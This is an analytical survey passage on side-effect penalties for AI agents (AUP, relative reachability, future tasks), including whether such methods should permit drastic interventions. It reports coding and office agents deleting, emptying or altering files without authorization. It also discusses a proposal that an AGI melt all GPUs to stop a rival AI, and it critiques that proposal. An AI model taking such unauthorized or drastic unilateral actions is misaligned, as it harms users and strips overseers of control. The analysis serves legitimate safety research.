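Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, agree that relative reachability scales badly, because the work of estimating every reachability function grows with the square of the number of states. The gridworlds had dozens of states, but SafeLife has billions, which makes at least $10^{18}$ pairs of states. Turner et al. therefore tried AUP with just one auxiliary reward.

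SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its side effects are the changes it causes to green patterns, which don't affect its reward. The agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it.

The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used its observations to train a neural network that compresses each observation into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for that reward. In most tasks, it then trained for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares it with an agent trained with the same learning algorithm, PPO, but without the penalty.

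| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward, compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The agent calculated its penalty from learned Q-values, without rollouts. This is good evidence that AUP can work without precise simulation. The last task matters most here, because nothing changes in the other three until the agent disturbs something. In that task, a simpler penalty for every difference from the starting state usually left the agent with no reward.

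The experimenters tested the agents on the same boards they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of boards. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than expected, and the experimenters could not explain why. When they raised the final value of $\lambda$ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving, as Lindner and colleagues would predict for a chaotic environment.

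SafeLife is also weak evidence about partial observability. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells around itself, so it would not see all of a larger board. But Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli write that AUP had not yet been evaluated in partially observable domains, so they did not count SafeLife as one.

### Acting on uncertain beliefs

Saisubramanian and colleagues had listed partial observability as an open problem before Schimpf and Fluri did. They considered an agent that learns about side effects from people's feedback. An agent that cannot see the full state has only a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and it can receive conflicting feedback for the same belief. For example, a robot may be unable to tell whether the floor under a box is bare or covered by a rug. Its owner objects when it pushes the box over the rug but not over bare floor. A robot that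 averages the feedback will be mildly cautious, while one that remembers the worst response may stop pushing boxes altogether.

Schimpf and Fluri suggest that an agent that doesn't know the exact consequences of an action could still reason about its own uncertainty. Burden, Hernandez-Orallo and Heigeartaigh (2022) tested a version of this in *How Sure to Be Safe?* by adding a confidence measure to existing agents and having a safety policy take over whenever confidence fell below a threshold. In SafeLife and another test environment, Vase World, the modified agents achieved better combinations of performance and safety than the originals. The approach depends on the agent being unsure when it is in danger, so it may not help with mistakes the agent is confident about, which could include the vacuum cleaner mistaking hair for dust.

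Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to beliefs directly. Let $b$ be the agent's current belief and $b'$ the belief it predicts for the next step if it takes an action. With $k$ auxiliary utilities $u^{(i)}$, each of which scores a state between 0 and 1, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]\Big|.$$

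Suppose a robot thinks there is a 30% chance that a vase stands behind a curtain, and that pushing through would break it. One utility is 1 if there is an unbroken vase and 0 otherwise, and another doesn't depend on vases. Pushing through reduces the expected value of the first from 0.3 to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the penalty is the average change, $0.3/2=0.15$. If the robot were certain that the vase was there, the penalty would be 0.5. The robot no longer needs to know the true state, but it still gets no penalty for breaking a vase it was certain wasn't there.

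The formula brings back two older problems. Nayebi defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the formula would again penalize the agent when the customer eats the sushi. The utilities also score only the next state, so a vase in mid-air still counts as whole unless the designers choose utilities that look ahead.

Nayebi ranks low impact fourth of five goals, below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and above the task itself. Nayebi proves that small errors in learning these goals lead to only a small probability of failure in a single step. An extension covers many steps, but only under very restrictive conditions. Each safety margin has to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The margin for low impact is smaller than the smallest of those weights, so it is less than a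 quarter of $B_{\max}$. It can therefore meet the condition only if $\gamma$ is below $1/9$. Such an agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, so it would give little weight to delayed effects.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Since 2022, researchers have begun to measure the side effects of language-model agents, which send emails and edit files for real users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the agent's project. The study concludes that neither agents nor their users can reliably tell how a command will affect the file system. This is a practical case of partial observability. The figures come from reported problems, so they don't show how often agents cause harm.

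*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 150 tasks, with one automatic check for success and another for a particular harm. One task required a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent solved this by emptying the first file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, frontier agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. The tasks are unusually hard to do safely because Chen and colleagues chose them from cases in which weaker agents had caused harm.

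*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a better idea of how often side effects occur in office work, although its tasks also contain deliberate traps. It tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted any change the user had not authorized as a side effect, so scoring the runs did not require predicting consequences. The models made such changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

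The models received the complete starting state of the simulated office, so hidden facts about the office cannot explain these errors. But they often didn't know what the user wanted. When a request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description, they acted without asking in 38.8% of cases, even though they were told to ask. On the other tasks, they made unauthorized changes in 8.4% of runs. A policy of asking for confirmation reduced side effects by 52% to 71% in the three models tested with it, but it also lowered their task success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

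## Should these methods ever allow a large intervention?

Schimpf and Fluri's third requirement is that a side-effect minimization method must allow high-impact interference, meaning drastic intervention in events. They argue that people want to deploy an aligned AGI, since there would be little point in building one otherwise, and that once deployed, it may have to do something drastic that nobody foresaw. For example, it may have to stop others from building an unaligned AGI that would prevent it from pursuing its goals. Their simplified example is an AGI that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems.

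Schimpf and Fluri concede that this may not fit with what other researchers want from an AGI. They think the disagreement depends on whether people expect an aligned AI to guard humanity against unaligned ones or expect some other protection. The only alternative they mention is to develop no AGI and ban progress in AI research. They leave out a middle option, in which an AI helps with the defence while people make the drastic decisions.

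Schimpf and Fluri list AUP's striving for "non-interference and corrigibility" (willingness to accept correction) among its faults. But its inventors made this one of the method's aims because they wanted to prevent an agent from resisting correction, however sure it is of being right.

Much of the argument depends on the AI being aligned, but designers add a side-effect penalty because they suspect that something is wrong with the reward. An agent with a faulty reward might also conclude that it has to take drastic action, so an exception for good drastic actions would rely on the very judgement that the penalty is meant to guard against. Schimpf and Fluri could reply that an AI may be right about large questions, such as whether humanity should survive, and still lack values for countless smaller things. Such an AI would need both a penalty and some freedom to intervene. But melting every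 GPU would affect hospitals, banks and power grids, so it is the kind of action for which the missing values matter most.

### Do the methods block every drastic action?

Current methods penalize lost options, and under relative reachability and future tasks the penalty for a drastic rescue can be zero. The formulas therefore do not support Schimpf and Fluri's claim that these methods prevent all high-impact actions except those that designers explicitly exempt, for instance by rewarding them.

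Suppose again that there are ten goal states and no discounting. By default, a rival AI ruins the world at step 100, after which only one of the ten goals is reachable. The agent can prevent this by melting the GPUs at step 1, which permanently rules out two other goals because they require GPUs. AUP has one auxiliary reward for each goal. The table shows the unweighted penalty for melting the GPUs.

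| Method | If the default world is not yet ruined | If the default world is ruined |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.2 | 0 |
| Future tasks | 0.2 | 0 |
| AUP, averaged over rewards | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Before the ruin, all ten goals are reachable in the default world and eight in the agent's world. Afterward, only one is reachable in the default world, while eight are still reachable in the agent's world, including that one. AUP penalizes gains, so it penalizes the agent for the seven extra goals, even though the agent has lost none compared with the default world.

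The baseline determines which column applies. With the initial baseline, the agent receives the penalty in the first column until step 100 and the one in the second column from then on. With the stepwise baseline, it receives the first column's penalty once, when it melts the GPUs. If rollouts extend past step 100, the second column applies from the start. Relative reachability would then let the agent melt the GPUs for any task reward, however small.

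Schimpf and Fluri acknowledge part of this when they remark that an agent using relative reachability could take good drastic actions under certain baselines and deviation measures, which contradicts their general claim. The remark should also cover the future tasks method, as the table shows. They are right, however, that relative reachability cannot distinguish good drastic actions from bad ones, since the agent also incurs no penalty for disabling an off switch.

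Removing the penalty for intervening does not give the agent a reason to intervene. If its task is to fetch coffee, neither method rewards it for saving the world, so it fetches the coffee and lets the rival arrive. Designers would have to include the rescue in the task reward, and Schimpf and Fluri doubt that anyone can list all such cases in advance. This is a better objection than the claim that the methods forbid intervention.

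### What would give the agent a reason to intervene?

Removing the baseline would do it. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a world of two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. By default the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and can never return, but the agent can keep it in $x_0$, from which both states are reachable. Let $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ be the probabilities that the future task is to reach $x_0$ or $x_1$. If the agent receives only the future-task bonus and no baseline filters it, the total after the first step is

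$$\gamma\lambda F(1)\quad\text{if it lets the world change,}\qquad \gamma\lambda\big(F(0)+\gamma F(1)\big)\quad\text{if it prevents the change.}$$

The agent does better by preventing the change when $F(0)>(1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, it prevents the change unless the task of reaching $x_1$ is at least 100 times as likely as the task of reaching $x_0$.

This agent protects humanity if $x_1$ is a world that a rival AI has ruined, but the same inequality makes it take a customer's dinner away if $x_1$ is a restaurant where the customer has eaten the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues added the baseline to keep the agent from interfering with the customer, which also removed its reason to stop the rival. They argue that bad outcomes of doing nothing don't count as side effects, because the agent does not cause them.

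If the guardian's and the thief's situations have the same states and transitions, a formula that uses only this structure has to treat them alike, whatever its baseline. Meeting the third requirement therefore takes some information about what people value. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Victoria Krakovna described side-effect research as a kind of "minimalistic value alignment". Krakovna's example was an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible, a catastrophe that can also be seen as a side effect.

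In Turner and colleagues' game between a person and an assistant, the assistant's probabilities for the possible rewards can reflect such information. The assistant doesn't filter out options that would vanish by default, so it would have a reason to stop the rival. Whether it would also take the sushi depends on how likely it thinks the true reward is to favour customers eating their dinner.

### How the future tasks method can switch itself off

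In an appendix, Schimpf and Fluri argue that a rival AI could neutralize the future tasks method. They assume that doing nothing would not stop the rival from destroying the Earth. They also call the agent aligned, which is odd because they assume that its task reward is unsafe and that its designers added the method's bonus for that reason.

The argument follows from the formula for a world without randomness. With $s_t$ as the actual state and $s'_t$ as the simulated state after inaction, each goal $i$ contributes

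$$\min\big(V_i^*(s_t),\,V_i^*(s'_t)\big).$$

1. The agent prevents the rival AI from emerging, so the real world stays intact and $V_i^*(s_t)$ is positive for most goals.
2. In the simulation nobody prevents it. The rival ruins the simulated world at some step $T$, and from then on $V_i^*(s'_t)=0$ for every goal the ruin has put out of reach.
3. The smaller of a positive number and zero is zero, so these goals contribute nothing, whatever the agent does in the real world.
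4. If the ruin leaves no goal reachable, the whole bonus is zero. Only the unsafe task reward remains, and the agent can smash every vase it has just saved without losing anything.

The derivation is correct, but the problem is more general than Schimpf and Fluri suggest, because it can arise without a rival AI. If an agent rescues a vase that would have fallen off a conveyor belt, the simulated vase is broken, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to keep the real one intact. The same is true of anything that would have been destroyed by default. Relative reachability with the initial baseline has the same gap, because it cannot count an option as lost if the baseline lacks that option.

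However, the method does not always lose all its effect. Schimpf and Fluri conclude that the bonus is zero, but they assume only that the rival makes a large majority of states unreachable. If one goal in ten stays reachable, the bonus is at most 0.1 before weighting, and the agent still loses that bonus if it makes this goal unreachable.

The deterrent also depends on whether the agent completes its task before the simulated ruin. If it does, it receives its bonus in full. If the task continues past the ruin, the deterrent weakens as the ruin approaches, because the agent collects the bonus in small instalments and a harmful act forfeits only those still to come. If a goal would otherwise keep the same value indefinitely, destroying it $m$ steps before the ruin forfeits a fraction $1-\gamma^m$ of the bonus that would be lost if no ruin were coming. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 63% at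 100 steps and 10% at 10 steps.

Krakovna and colleagues intended part of this result. They wanted the agent to be indifferent to tasks that would be impossible by default, so that it would not interfere to keep them possible. But the formula can't withhold credit for a rescue without also permitting later damage to what the agent rescued.

When events are random, the bonus can reward an agent for interfering. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose random events occur independently in the real and simulated worlds. If the agent does nothing, the vase is intact in both with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. If the agent keeps the person out, that probability rises to $1\times0.9=0.9$, which increases the expected bonus. Similarly, if a rival has a 50% chance of ruining everything when the agent does nothing, preventing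 this doubles the expected bonus from 0.25 to 0.5 of its maximum.

Krakovna and colleagues would prefer both worlds to share the same random events, which would remove this incentive. They say it is unclear how to do so outside a simulator.

### Would a stepwise baseline help?

A stepwise baseline avoids the failure in the appendix because it starts each comparison from the real state of the world one step earlier. By then the agent has already stopped the rival, so breaking a vase still removes options that doing nothing would have kept.

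But the stepwise method handles delayed effects badly, even with rollouts. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the store and should then close it so that the wind doesn't break a vase. With rollouts, the method penalizes the agent for opening the door because this would lead to a broken vase. The agent receives this penalty even if it closes the door a moment later. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving the door open, and closing it only takes time.

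AUP does worse here. Closing the door saves a vase that would break if the agent did nothing. AUP counts this as a gain, so it penalizes the agent a second time. If a broken vase counts for 0.4, the total penalties before weighting are as follows.

| Comparison | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Initial baseline, losses only | 0.4 | 0 |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts, losses only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
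| Stepwise baseline with rollouts, gains and losses | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Krakovna and colleagues recommend the initial baseline for this reason, although it can lead an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt. To prevent that, they suggest giving the agent a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt, so that the agent has no reason to put the vase back. It is reasonable to expect designers to describe what a task is meant to achieve, even though they can't list everything the agent should avoid.

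The same remedy would work for the rival AI if designers rewarded the agent in every state where no unaligned AI exists. But they would have to decide in advance that stopping unaligned AI is worth drastic action, and a mistake in their definition of "unaligned" could be disastrous.

### Letting people approve drastic actions

In the comments under the report, one commenter asked whether a side-effect method could work like a strong initial assumption that the agent gradually learns to override. Schimpf agreed that starting with more restrictions made sense, and compared this to how control engineers explore where a system is stable without leaving the stable region. Schimpf added that people could instead approve high-impact actions, provided they understood the consequences of both acting and doing nothing.

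Another commenter, whom Schimpf calls Ben, proposed that an agent should stop whenever its task conflicts with its low-impact goal and report the side effect to a supervisor. The supervisor could then permit that side effect by writing it into the task. Schimpf replied that almost every decision involves some conflict, if only because doing one thing means not doing another, so people would end up making nearly all the decisions. Schimpf found the idea promising for a system that makes only a few decisions, but doubted that people could understand an AGI's plans.

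The first difficulty seems manageable. The agent could ask for approval only when its penalty exceeds some limit, which would rarely happen when it fetches coffee. The second is harder, because the plans that most need approval are likely to be the hardest for people to understand.

Ben then suggested that the agent learn to predict the supervisor's decisions and act alone when it is confident enough. Schimpf objected that confidence depends on how many options there are. An agent choosing between two equally good mugs gives each a probability of 50%, while one choosing among ten gives each 10%, so a fixed threshold would stop the second agent for no good reason. This objection applies if confidence means the probability of choosing an action, but it applies less to Ben's proposal, because the agent could predict whether the supervisor would approve a single plan, however many other plans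 there are.

A more serious problem is that such predictions can be accurate on average but badly wrong about rare, drastic interventions. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a low training error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the true reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and drastic interventions make up one in 10,000 training examples. A model that scores a terrible intervention at 1 instead of 0, but is otherwise perfect, has an average error of at most 0.0001, yet an agent that maximizes this learned reward may choose that intervention every time.

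People's feedback could also determine the weights on possible future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues used a uniform distribution over these goals but suggested learning it from people. If people gave the two goals that require GPUs a combined weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the penalty for melting the GPUs would be a tenth as large. But the baseline would still exclude the goals that the rival would have destroyed, so better weights would reduce the penalty for a justified intervention without giving the agent a reason to carry it out.

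### Whose options count?

All three methods measure what the agent itself can reach or earn. If a robot locks its owner out of a room and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could reach before, so relative reachability gives no penalty. Similarly, an AI that is supposed to guard humanity could take every important decision away from people without losing any of its own options. AUP would penalize the power the AI gained, but not the power people lost.

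People can also lose knowledge. If a robot tidies keys into a drawer, it has broken nothing and can fetch them at any time, but their owner no longer knows where they are. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen et al., 2022) studies unintended changes to what agents know or believe, and describes a way for a reinforcement learning agent to avoid harmful ones in some cases.

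Schimpf and Fluri call for methods that work with several different agents. Suppose a building has two exits, and two robots each park in front of a different one. If each robot assumes that the other won't move, each finds that one exit remains open and receives no penalty, even though together they trap everyone inside. If each takes the other's move into account, each finds that its own move closed the last exit, and both are penalized for the whole loss. A method for several agents therefore also needs a rule for dividing responsibility.
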